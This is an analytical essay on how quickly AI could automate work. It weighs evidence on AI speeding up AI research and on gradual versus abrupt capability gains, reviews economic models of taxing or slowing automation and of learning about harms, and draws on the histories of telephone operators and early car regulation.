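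The averages also hide a lot of variation. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI's interviewees complained about the agents' research judgement and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, that model's successor.

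These companies use AI far more deeply than the wider economy does. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, which would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest use reaches up to $23,000 a day. In the economy as a whole, AI saves workers about 2% of their hours.

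Whether all this speeds up AI progress is a separate matter, and companies disagree about it. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it. When METR included models from all developers, progress was only 1.4 times as fast as before.

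Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research and development end to end, and that people remain involved even where AI has automated some components. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, whom The News International describes as Google DeepMind's chief, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements may be true if AI's contribution grew quickly in the autumn, or if AI can be a "major factor" in gains without causing "significant acceleration". Either way, it would be unwise to rely heavily on one company's account of itself.

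Bottlenecks could explain why heavy use of AI doesn't always produce faster progress. Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that if other research work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a limit. If coding takes up half of researchers' time, even instant coding can't do more than double their output. The same arithmetic applies to Cowen's drug trials, but the other half of AI research includes work like choosing experiments and interpreting results, which AI may also learn to do.

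The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

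Their methods put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. Most of the methods extrapolate a simple trend, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated. The earliest date comes from keeping only the runs of their existing model that match METR's estimate, which they interpret as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of that model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. The model may therefore be wrong, but the estimate may be wrong instead, since it depends on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration AI caused.

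The group's record is mixed but not bad. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on the group's quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasts have moved earlier during 2026 as evidence came in, and they could move again in either direction. 2027 is a serious possibility that governments should plan for, but it is weaker as a central estimate.

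People outside the companies would struggle to check any of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers, it said. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains, and suggest that planners revise their longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of it. Anthropic's figure, which measures something slightly different, rose from under 1% to 26% in six months.

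### Why the shock might be smaller

The whole economy can move at once only if λ rises in almost every sector, and sectors face different obstacles. A bank may need to replace its old computer systems, a hospital may need clear rules on who pays for an AI's mistakes, and a building firm needs robots. Licensing laws in medicine, law and finance restrict which tasks AI can perform. A better model doesn't directly remove any of these obstacles.

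Reliability may also improve too gradually for firms to adopt AI at the same time. Tawil cites tests by Narayanan and Kapoor in which nearly two years of rapid progress in capability brought only modest gains in reliability. If that continues, firms that can tolerate a few mistakes will adopt AI before those that can't, and adoption will be spread over years. The tests only covered models up to the end of 2025.

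Faster AI research would not remove the physical and legal limits. A superhuman AI researcher could greatly raise C for work done on a computer, but it couldn't install a boiler. Lifland and colleagues forecast what AI will be able to do, but the economic effect would still depend on λ. Governments can also deliberately raise or lower λ by relaxing or tightening the rules.

In the earlier illustration, suppose that only 15 points of the 50-point gap are computer work in lightly regulated firms. If λ rises to 50% there and stays at 5% for the other 35 points, AI's share of all work initially rises by about 9 points a year. That is much less than the 25 points a year if λ rose to 50% everywhere, but it is nearly four times the old pace, and most of the increase would fall on a few occupations. If those occupations make up a quarter of all work, AI's share of their work would initially rise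 by 30 percentage points a year. Slow change in hospitals and on building sites would give those workers no extra time, though they might be able to look for jobs there.

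## Do AI capabilities improve gradually or in jumps?

How much warning workers get also depends on whether AI capabilities improve gradually or in jumps. If AI went from failing most two-hour tasks to completing most of them within a few months, workers could have little warning even if firms adopted it at a steady pace. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026), a paper by researchers at MIT FutureTech, calls this pattern a "crashing wave" and contrasts it with a "rising tide", in which AI gets better at many kinds of task at once over several years. It concludes that AI progress looks like a rising tide and that governments therefore still have time to prepare.

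### The evidence for a rising tide

Mertens and colleagues started from the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time, which left about 63% of the tasks. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of each selected task, in about 150 words, with all the information needed to do it. The results so far cover 6,648 tasks.

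The team collected answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers, five for each example, without knowing that AI had written them. They scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A 7 means the manager could use the answer as is, though it barely meets the requirements. An 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. Of more than 60,000 ratings, 60% were 7 or higher, which the researchers count as success. About 50% were at least 8, and 27% were 9.

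They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of success changes with the length of the task:

ln(p/(1 - p)) = a - b × log10(T)

Here p is the chance of success and T is the time a person would need. The ratio p/(1 - p) is the odds, so a 60% chance means odds of 1.5 to 1. A better model has a higher a, which raises its chance of success at every task length. The slope, b, determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues estimate that b is 0.27, so making a task ten times longer lowers the odds of success by about 24%. If the odds start at 1.5, they fall to about 1.15, and the success rate falls only from 60% to 53.4%.

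How steeply success falls with task length determines which tasks a better model can newly do. On a steep curve, a model nearly always completes short tasks and nearly always fails long ones, so an improved model starts to succeed on a narrow band of tasks it used to fail. On a flat curve, the same improvement raises success a little on tasks of every length. The ratings fit the flat curve. Models from 2025 did better than those from 2023–24 by about the same amount on short and long tasks. The slope was also shallow in each of 22 groups of occupations, and in about half of them the researchers couldn't distinguish it from zero.

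Gradual improvement can still be fast. The best models' success rate on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. At that pace, the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, and by 2030 AI would produce an acceptable answer on 88% to 97% of the study's tasks, depending on their length. For answers as good as an average worker's, the range is 85% to 96%.

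Mertens and colleagues think gradual progress gives policymakers time to respond. AI is unlikely, in their view, to go from doing a group of tasks badly to outperforming workers at them within a single year, so people can see the change coming. "Because the change is gradual, there is a window to adapt," Mertens told Murray in *How will AI automation hit*. But workers can't easily avoid the change by moving to other text-based tasks, because AI is improving at those too.

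### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, shows more abrupt improvement. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR times skilled professionals on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, then has AI agents attempt each task several times and checks the results automatically. It fits a logistic curve for each model to find the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

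A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long an AI agent works on them, since agents usually finish them several times faster than a person. Nor does it mean that an agent can do two hours of an experienced employee's work, because METR designs tasks that a newcomer with no background knowledge could do.

For years the horizon doubled about every seven months, and METR (2026) found the same rate in January with a larger set of tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure by adding tasks that take people far longer. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and recent models can finish some tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. At the old rate, the horizon grew about 3.3-fold in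 a year. At the new rate, it grows about tenfold.

Some apparent jumps may be noise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the longest AI time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12 within two and a half months early in 2026, which made a January forecast look much too cautious. But the 95% confidence interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tried several ways of treating uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in those human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

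The time-horizon scale can also mislead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that those taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Neither reanalysis undermines the overall trend, which is still very steep.

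### Why the two methods disagree

Mertens and colleagues fitted their kind of curve to METR's original data and got a slope of 1.08, four times as steep as the slope for their own data. The table shows the difference for two hypothetical models that both succeed on 60% of one-hour tasks.

| Time a person needs | Success with the MIT slope (0.27) | Success with the METR slope (1.08) |
| --- | --- | --- |
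| 6 minutes | 66% | 82% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 53% | 34% |
| 100 hours | 47% | 15% |

The slopes imply different amounts of warning for any one kind of task. On the MIT trend, the success rate takes almost 11 years to climb from 10% to 90%. With METR's slope and a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, it takes about 4 years. The comparison is rough because METR's slope comes from older tasks and models than the doubling time does.

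Mertens and colleagues report an even shorter doubling time than METR's, 2.7 months, mostly because their success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer. On such a flat curve, a small improvement moves the 50% point to much longer tasks. With the same yearly gain in the odds of success on a curve as steep as METR's, the horizon would double only every nine or ten months. The researchers therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates, which seems right for judging when a firm could rely on AI.

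The studies most likely disagree because they tested different kinds of tasks. When each step depends on the last, small errors add up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes ten steps 90% of the time but a hundred steps 37% of the time. Much software work is like this, and one serious bug can make an automated check fail, whereas a manager may accept a marketing plan with a weak paragraph. The models in the MIT study also wrote a single answer of up to 700 words, while METR's agents work through many steps with tools.

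Errors in the task times could also flatten the MIT curve, because workers estimated the times and nobody measured them. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap, which is implausible. But this calculation doesn't account for the effect of the task descriptions. A week-long task may be hard mainly because somebody has to find the facts, talk to colleagues and fix what goes wrong. A 150-word description that supplies the facts removes much of that difficulty, and probably removes more from long tasks than from short ones.

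The MIT results are better evidence about how well a chatbot could help with ordinary office writing and analysis, while METR's are better evidence about agents that take on whole projects. Such agents matter more for replacing jobs, although METR's tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success and finds that estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times longer than the horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks. Horizons also grow at different rates in different fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found doubling times from about 3 months for competition mathematics to about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software.

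METR's newer tests include work that is hard to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Yet the newest models were "borderline above the bar" on these tests, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Progress in judgement, at least, looks more gradual than sudden.

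### Does gradual progress leave a window for policy?

The MIT projection probably overestimates what AI can do in a real office, where the necessary information may be in an old database or in somebody's head. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat their success rates as automation rates.

But their projection may also be too slow, although they call it an upper bound because growth in computing power may not last. The newest models it uses date from August 2025, before the roughly twofold speed-up that METR estimates for Anthropic's models. That speed-up may not extend to ordinary office tasks. Epoch AI has found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically, which makes it easier to train models.

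The shape of the curve is also weaker evidence than it seems. Mertens and colleagues looked for waves along only one dimension, task length, which explains very little of why AI succeeds at some tasks and fails at others. A wave could still occur along another dimension. For example, if agents became good at operating a company's accounting software, many tasks that depend on it might become feasible at about the same time, whether they take ten minutes or ten hours. The study would miss this because its tasks involve no software.

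Even smooth progress in capability can have abrupt economic effects. Suppose a firm is deciding whether to let AI do a task unchecked, and a failure costs nine times as much as a success saves. The firm loses money at an 89% success rate and makes money at 91%. In general, it breaks even at a success rate of r/(1 + r), where r is the cost of a failure divided by the saving from a success. The table shows when the best models would reach three of these break-even rates on 1.5-hour tasks. The middle column extends the MIT trend, and the last column assumes that progress has been twice as fast since the study's newest models.

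| Cost of a failure, relative to the saving from a success | Success rate needed | MIT trend | Twice as fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 75% | Early 2026 | Late 2025 |
| 9 times | 90% | Autumn 2028 | Early 2027 |
| 99 times | 99% | 2034 | 2030 |

The costs are invented, and the 99% row is especially uncertain because small changes in the formula have large effects near the top of the curve. Still, the table suggests that differences in the cost of failure spread out adoption more than smooth progress does. Firms with similar costs could switch at nearly the same time, even without a price cut or recession.

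Tasks are more likely to become worth automating at around the same time if AI's success rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer. On the MIT trend, ten-hour tasks reach any given success rate only nine months after one-hour tasks. Even tasks that take about five days, longer than about 99% of those in the study, reach it a little over two years after six-minute tasks. So although AI improves gradually on each task, tasks of very different lengths reach the same threshold close together. If the tasks in an occupation all have similar costs of failure, most of them could become worth automating within a couple of years, after a long period in which AI was visibly improving but not quite good enough.

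Averages may hide sharper changes in individual tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, an AI system that attempted the same METR task repeatedly either succeeded every time or failed every time. A firm that knows which tasks its AI always gets right could use it for those tasks long before the average looks good enough. We can't tell from the MIT ratings whether office tasks behave the same way, because each model answered each example only once.

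How long policymakers have to act therefore depends on the kind of work. A marketing agency that can easily replace a bad draft may have passed its threshold already, if its staff can give AI all the information the task requires. A hospital that uses AI to write discharge instructions might not reach its threshold until the 2030s.

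## When does a slower transition help workers and society?

Extra time helps workers only if they use it to move into other jobs, and economists find that few people do so in any one year. The reallocation rate, the share of workers in disrupted jobs who move to other work each year, therefore matters as much as the speed of the technology. A slower transition might also help society learn about a technology's harms before everybody depends on it, if people can learn about those harms without using it.

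### How quickly do workers leave disrupted jobs?

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) studies whether governments should slow a disruption. In the model, the economy consists of "islands", each representing one kind of job, such as data entry. All workers start with the same wage. Then a machine or a foreign supplier begins to make what some of the islands make, at a cost that falls over time along an S-curve. Workers on those islands can't earn more than their competitor costs, so their pay keeps falling. Pay on the other islands rises because the economy produces more. Each year a fixed share of the workers on a disrupted island moves to an undisrupted one. In the long run everybody has moved and earns more than before.

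If α is the reallocation rate, the number of workers still on a disrupted island after t years is:

L(t) = L(0) × e^(-αt)

Half of them have left after 0.69/α years.

Lehr and Restrepo infer the reallocation rate, α, from Americans' incomes. People who held routine jobs in 1985 saw their wages grow 16% less by 2007 than similar workers did, which was about 70% of the full decline in pay for those jobs. If they could easily have moved to other work, the decline would hardly have hurt them. A reallocation rate of 2.7% a year reproduces their loss.

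The "China shock" gives an even lower rate. Between 1991 and 2007, Chinese imports into the United States grew by an average of 11% of US manufacturing value added. Lehr and Restrepo cite a study by David Autor and colleagues, in which the average worker in an exposed industry lost about half a year's earnings in total between 1992 and 2007, compared with unexposed workers. This implies a rate of 1.8% a year. Lehr and Restrepo also get 3% for Colombia, which abruptly opened its economy to imports in 1990.

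| Disruption | Workers who move each year | Years until half have moved | Years until half have moved or retired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automation of routine jobs, US | 2.7% | 26 | 15 |
| Chinese imports, US | 1.8% | 39 | 18 |
| Opening to trade, Colombia | 3% | 23 | 14 |

The last column adds the 2% of workers who retire each year in the model. Their replacements start on undisrupted islands, so much of the adjustment happens through retirement.

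These rates are very low given the warning times in the earlier adoption examples. At 2.7% a year, 42% of the affected workers would move during the 20 years of warning on the 30-year curve, or 61% including retirements. Only 10% would move during the 4 years of warning on the 6-year curve, or 17% including retirements. Even these estimates are generous, because they assume that people start leaving as soon as the signal appears.

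The rates may not apply to AI. They come from disruptions that left most of the economy untouched, and they give a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old the same chance of moving.

### Why might a tax help when slower progress doesn't?

Lehr and Restrepo find that governments should temporarily tax the technology or the imports. For routine jobs, they derive a tax on automation of 7.5–10% from 1985 to 1995, falling to 1% by 2020 in the version with the fastest phase-out. For Chinese imports, the tax is 5–10% from 1991 to 2000, falling to 1% by 2005 in the fastest version. These figures depend on how well households can save, borrow and share risks. Across four scenarios, the initial rates range from 7% to 16% for automation and from 6% to 15% for imports.

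Without a tax, people who started in routine jobs lose the equivalent of 1–3% of their lifetime consumption. The tax turns this loss into a small gain and reduces other workers' gain of about 8% by 1–2 percentage points. It does less for workers hurt by Chinese imports, who make up only 1.6% of the workforce. They lose 9.5–12% without the tax, which reduces that loss by 1–3 percentage points.

When households can save, the best policy keeps the technology out almost completely for the first four or five years. Lehr and Restrepo compare this to announcing the technology in advance. The warning gives workers time to save and lets some leave before their pay falls.

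Slower technological progress would not have helped in the case of either automation or Chinese imports, even without taxes. If automation had improved 50% more slowly and still reached the same level, average welfare would have been 0.42% lower. For Chinese imports, the loss would have been 0.05%.

Suppose a worker does a job for $100 and a machine can do it for $90. A 10% tax raises the machine's cost to $99, so the worker can earn $99 instead of $90, and the government collects $9 that it can give back to people each time a firm uses the machine. If engineers had instead built a worse machine that costs $99 to run, the worker would also earn $99, but the extra $9 would go on things like electricity and repairs.

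Most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe look more like the worse machine than the tax. An insurer that takes ten years to reorganise its work delays the harm to its clerks, but it also loses ten years of savings, and the delay raises no revenue. Delay may still be worth it for other reasons, such as safety, but it seems an expensive way to protect pay.

This result could differ for AI. Lehr and Restrepo show that slower progress can raise or lower welfare when governments don't tax the technology. Faster progress is most likely to raise welfare when disrupted workers' spending falls only a little, they move to new work quickly, and the technology improves slowly at first. Rapid early progress in AI would violate the last condition, and the reallocation rates above suggest that workers wouldn't move quickly either.

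The case for the tax depends on several other assumptions:

- **Other jobs stay good.** The tax is temporary because disrupted workers eventually reach islands where pay is higher. If AI kept spreading to those islands, as in Leicht's displacement phase, a temporary tax would only postpone the loss.
- **Governments can't find the losers.** If a government could cheaply identify displaced workers, it could pay them directly and leave the technology untaxed. In practice this is hard. For each dollar that US workers lost to import competition, payments from the programme meant for them rose by less than a cent.
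- **The tax doesn't discourage people from leaving.** If better pay persuades workers to stay, the government should phase the tax out faster, and in some versions of the model it should later subsidise automation.

The best pace for a transition depends on how quickly workers move to other jobs. In Colombia, the average effective tariff on manufactured goods fell by 45 percentage points between 1990 and 1992. According to Lehr and Restrepo, the government should have cut tariffs more gradually and kept about a quarter of the initial protection in 2000. The rapid cut would have been right only if workers left the affected industries at about 20% a year, a rate at which half would have left within three and a half years.

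### What if displaced workers can't borrow?

In the islands model, the reason for a tax is to share the gains more fairly. Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, find a reason that doesn't depend on caring about fairness. In their model, displaced workers wait for a chance to change occupation, go through unemployment or retraining, and are permanently less productive in the new job because some of their skills don't transfer. They expect to earn more later and want to borrow until then, but lenders won't lend them enough.

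Firms automate too quickly because they weigh future gains as their shareholders do and ignore displaced workers' more urgent need for money. Automation raises output mostly in later years, after displaced workers have found new jobs. Shareholders can wait for those gains, so if the interest rate is 5%, they will give up $100 this year to get $106 next year. A displaced worker who has run out of savings might prefer $100 now to $130 next year.

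Beraja and Zorzi estimate that a government should use taxes to at least halve the speed of automation, then stop taxing it in the long run. This would raise welfare by about 4%, or about 6% if the government also values equality. Paying $10,000 to each worker whose job is automated would achieve less, because it does little for workers who are still short of money several years later. Combining the payments with the tax also produces large gains.

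Firms' choices are inefficient in this way only if workers both take time to move to new jobs and can't borrow freely against their future pay. In a version of the model where households had much more savings, the gains from slowing automation were much smaller, though still larger than the gains from payments alone. The argument would probably also be weaker for an AI system that raised output immediately, without displaced workers having to move first.

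### Can new generations do the adjusting?

*Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares how American men moved into the occupations that benefited from two waves of technology. Around 1900, innovations such as electricity and assembly lines raised demand for jobs such as machinist and toolmaker. Employment in these occupations grew quickly, and older and younger workers contributed about equally. After 1980, computers and communications technology raised relative pay in the occupations that used them most, but relative employment there grew only after 2000, and younger workers accounted for all of that growth.

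They attribute the difference to how specific the required skills were. In 1900, workers elsewhere already did tasks fairly similar to those of factory workers. In 1980, most older workers did tasks less similar to those in computer-intensive occupations. When older workers can't move, pay in the growing occupations rises further, which encourages people starting their careers to learn the new skills. The economy then adjusts at roughly the speed at which generations replace each other.

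In the model, the welfare loss from the slow transition would have been about a third smaller if older workers had responded strongly to the higher pay instead of not at all.

The study is about people entering growing occupations, whereas the reallocation rates above describe people leaving shrinking ones, but experienced workers move slowly in both cases. A slower transition should help most when AI requires unfamiliar skills, because it lets more of the adjustment happen through young people's career choices.

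However, the model assumes that each new generation knows how relative pay will change over its working life. A student who starts a four-year degree while AI is improving quickly can't know that. If young people often choose the wrong skills, generational change will contribute less to the adjustment. Adjustment through generational change also requires firms to keep hiring beginners, which is one reason to watch how young workers fare in the jobs most exposed to AI.

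### What happened to telephone operators?

The slow automation of telephone exchanges is a test of these ideas. In the early 1900s, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. In the 1880s, inventors had developed mechanical switching, which connects calls without an operator. AT&T, the dominant US telephone company, began to adopt it only in the late 1910s and took nearly a century to automate the work completely.

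*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023) explains why AT&T took so long to automate telephone switching. Operators, who at one time made up more than half of its workforce, were central to almost everything else the company did. AT&T had to adapt both the technology and its organisation before it could automate, and even then automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets. AI adopters face similar problems when one task is connected to many others.

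Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in over half of the US telephone network. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), Feigenbaum and Gross compare cities that changed over at different times to study the effect on young women. Automation eliminated most operators' jobs, but it didn't reduce overall employment among young women who entered adulthood after the change. Growth in clerical and service work, including some new kinds of jobs, made up for the loss.

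The women who were already operators did worse. A decade later, they were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or no longer working. This fits the evidence that economies adjust largely through new generations.

The technology's slow national spread gave these operators little protection. An operator could have known about mechanical switching for years without knowing when AT&T would convert her exchange. A long warning for an occupation may therefore give a particular worker little warning. Lehr and Restrepo's announcement effect depends on people knowing and believing a date, and AI adoption rarely has an announced date.

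In the 1920s and 1930s, young women could turn to clerical work because employers were hiring more clerks and switching machines couldn't do the clerks' work. Today's AI, however, is good at a lot of clerical work. If it reduces jobs in several office occupations at once, new workers may have more trouble finding work than they did then.

### Does waiting help society learn about harms?

Job losses are one possible harm from AI, and others may be hard to foresee. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but might turn out to be disastrous. In their model, each sector can use the old technology or the new one. If a disaster happens, sectors using the new one suffer damage, and some of them can't switch back.

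Nobody knows in advance whether a disaster will come, but each year without one makes it less likely that one ever will. In the paper's example, the initial probability is 20%, and a disaster that is going to happen takes 20 years on average to arrive. The probability falls to about 13% after ten years without a disaster, 8% after twenty and 3% after forty.

A sector should switch to the new technology when the gain exceeds the expected loss. That loss depends on the chance of a disaster in the near future, the chance of being unable to switch back, and the size of the damage. The least dangerous sectors should therefore switch first. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, damage is between one and five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors cannot switch back.

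If the technology raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth delays full adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because it makes the future so much richer that a few years' delay matters relatively little. In this example, though, faster growth should make adoption start sooner. Solving the paper's equation for the least dangerous sector gives a start after about 18 years with slow growth and about 9 with fast growth.

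The numbers are illustrative. The initial probability is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and most of the others can't be measured. The surprising result about growth also holds only when the damage is large. When the damage in a sector is smaller than its output from the new technology, faster growth should speed up adoption there.

Irreversibility matters even more. Waiting is valuable in this model only because some sectors may be unable to switch back immediately after a disaster. If they all could, each should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old one.

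Firms adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which may be terrible for democracy but profitable for a social media company. They suggest taxing the technology more in sectors where firms ignore more of the harm, or temporarily banning it in the most dangerous sectors while allowing it elsewhere. A regulator would need some idea of which sectors are dangerous, but wouldn't need to know the exact size of the damage.

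### What if people learn only by using AI?

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed regardless of how many sectors use the technology. They justify this by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead uses a two-period model. If the technology is harmful, people discover this in the first period with a probability equal to the share of the economy that uses it. For example, if a third of the economy uses a harmful technology, there is a one in three chance of finding out.

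Suppose that AI would bring a benefit of 10 in each period if the whole economy used it, but has a 52% chance of also doing damage of 20. On average it loses 0.4 in the first period, so a regulator who couldn't learn anything would reject it. But if the regulator can undo adoption, it should allow AI everywhere, because it can stop AI after the first period if AI turns out to be harmful. There is a 48% chance that AI is harmless and brings a benefit of 10 in the second period, which adds 4.8 on average. The total is an average gain of 4.4, ignoring interest.

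Now suppose the regulator can't undo adoption. If the whole economy adopts AI and it turns out to be harmful, the economy also loses 10 in the second period, so full adoption produces an average loss of 0.8. If half of the economy tries AI first, and the rest adopts it only if no harm appears, the average gain is 0.7. A cautious trial is better than both a ban and full adoption. The table gives Gans's general results for how the chance to learn should change adoption in the first period.

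| How regulators learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By seeing AI in use | Adopt faster | Slow down if optimistic about AI, but start using it if moderately pessimistic |
| By testing or waiting | No change | Slow down if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

So the case for delay depends on being able to learn without using AI and on adoption being hard to undo. If learning requires using AI, some early use is often better than none, and if adoption is easy to undo, waiting brings no extra benefit from learning.

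This makes shallow use of AI less reassuring. If 6% of the economy used AI in Gans's model, matching AI's share of US work hours, and the initial chance of harm were 20%, a period without any sign of harm would lower that chance only to 19%. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, ten years without any sign of harm lower the chance from 20% to 13%, however little people use the technology. Slow diffusion may therefore give society more time but less evidence about harm each year.

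The better assumption depends on the harm. Testers can find many technical faults before release, but Gans points out that laboratory tests can miss how people change their behaviour. A summary of Gans's argument in Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to judge without real use. Even a narrow technical tool may have faults that appear only in real use, as happened with Epic's sepsis tool.

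Gans leaves out some things that would make early use less attractive. In the model, every sign of harm is correct, and a single regulator acts on it at once. In reality, companies may hide problems, and regulators may take years to respond. Countries can also learn from each other's mistakes, so each has a reason to let others go first. Spending on protection, such as cybersecurity or support for displaced workers, can make the harms smaller and so reduce the need to learn quickly.

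Education may be the hardest case, because people may discover the harm only after students have used AI for years. Acemoglu and Lensman think schools might then be unable to give it up. Gans's result for irreversible adoption suggests starting with some schools and holding others back. That would work only if someone measured what students learned in both groups and the schools that waited could keep AI out.

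## Did institutions use the slow spread of cars to adapt?

Cars are a good test of whether institutions use slow diffusion to adapt, because cars took decades to spread and their harm was obvious early on. The US record is mixed. States and cities wrote rules for drivers and streets within about thirty years, but the federal government issued no safety standards for cars sold to the public until 1967. By then, about 1.5 million people had died on American roads.

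### How fast did cars and road deaths spread?

The table gives official figures from the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026).

| Year | Registered vehicles | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles driven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1910 | 0.5 million | 1,599 | 44.7 |
| 1920 | 9.2 million | 12,155 | 25.5 |
| 1930 | 26.7 million | 31,204 | 15.1 |
| 1950 | 49.2 million | 33,186 | 7.2 |
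| 1960 | 73.9 million | 36,399 | 5.1 |
| 1966 | 93.9 million | 50,894 | 5.5 |
| 1972 | 118.8 million | 55,600 | 4.4 |
| 2024 | 297.5 million | 39,254 | 1.2 |

Cars spread quickly in the 1910s and more slowly afterward. The number of vehicles grew about twentyfold between 1910 and 1920, doubling about every 2.3 years, and then took another forty years to grow eightfold.

The US had roughly 24 million households in 1920 and 30 million in 1930, so the number of vehicles per 100 households rose from about 38 to 89. The share of households with a car was lower, because the vehicle count includes trucks and some families had two cars. It was lower still in cities, where most families had no car around 1930, according to Peter Norton's *Fighting Traffic* (2008).

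Annual car deaths passed 1,000 in 1909, 10,000 in 1918 and 30,000 in 1930. They then stayed at roughly the 1930 level for three decades, apart from the war years. An official who took the 1909 figure as a warning therefore had 21 years before deaths reached that level.

### Which rules came early?

New York State began registering cars in 1901. Massachusetts and Missouri passed the first driver's licence laws in 1903, and Rhode Island introduced the first driving test in 1908, according to the federal table *Year of First State Driver License Law and First Driver Examination* (1997). Cleveland installed an electric traffic signal in 1914, and Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory in 1927.

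Early speed limits were strict. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) finds that the median state limit for cities was 10 miles an hour in 1906. Police could hardly enforce such limits, but legislators clearly saw the car as a dangerous newcomer on streets that belonged to everybody.

National coordination began in December 1924, when Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover opened a conference on road deaths. More than 900 people attended, including police, civic groups and the car industry, according to Transportation History's *1924* (2021). About fifteen months later, in March 1926, a second conference approved a model law, the Uniform Vehicle Code. Roads & Bridges' *Not Having Impact* describes the code as a collection of the best features of existing state laws on registration, licensing and driving.

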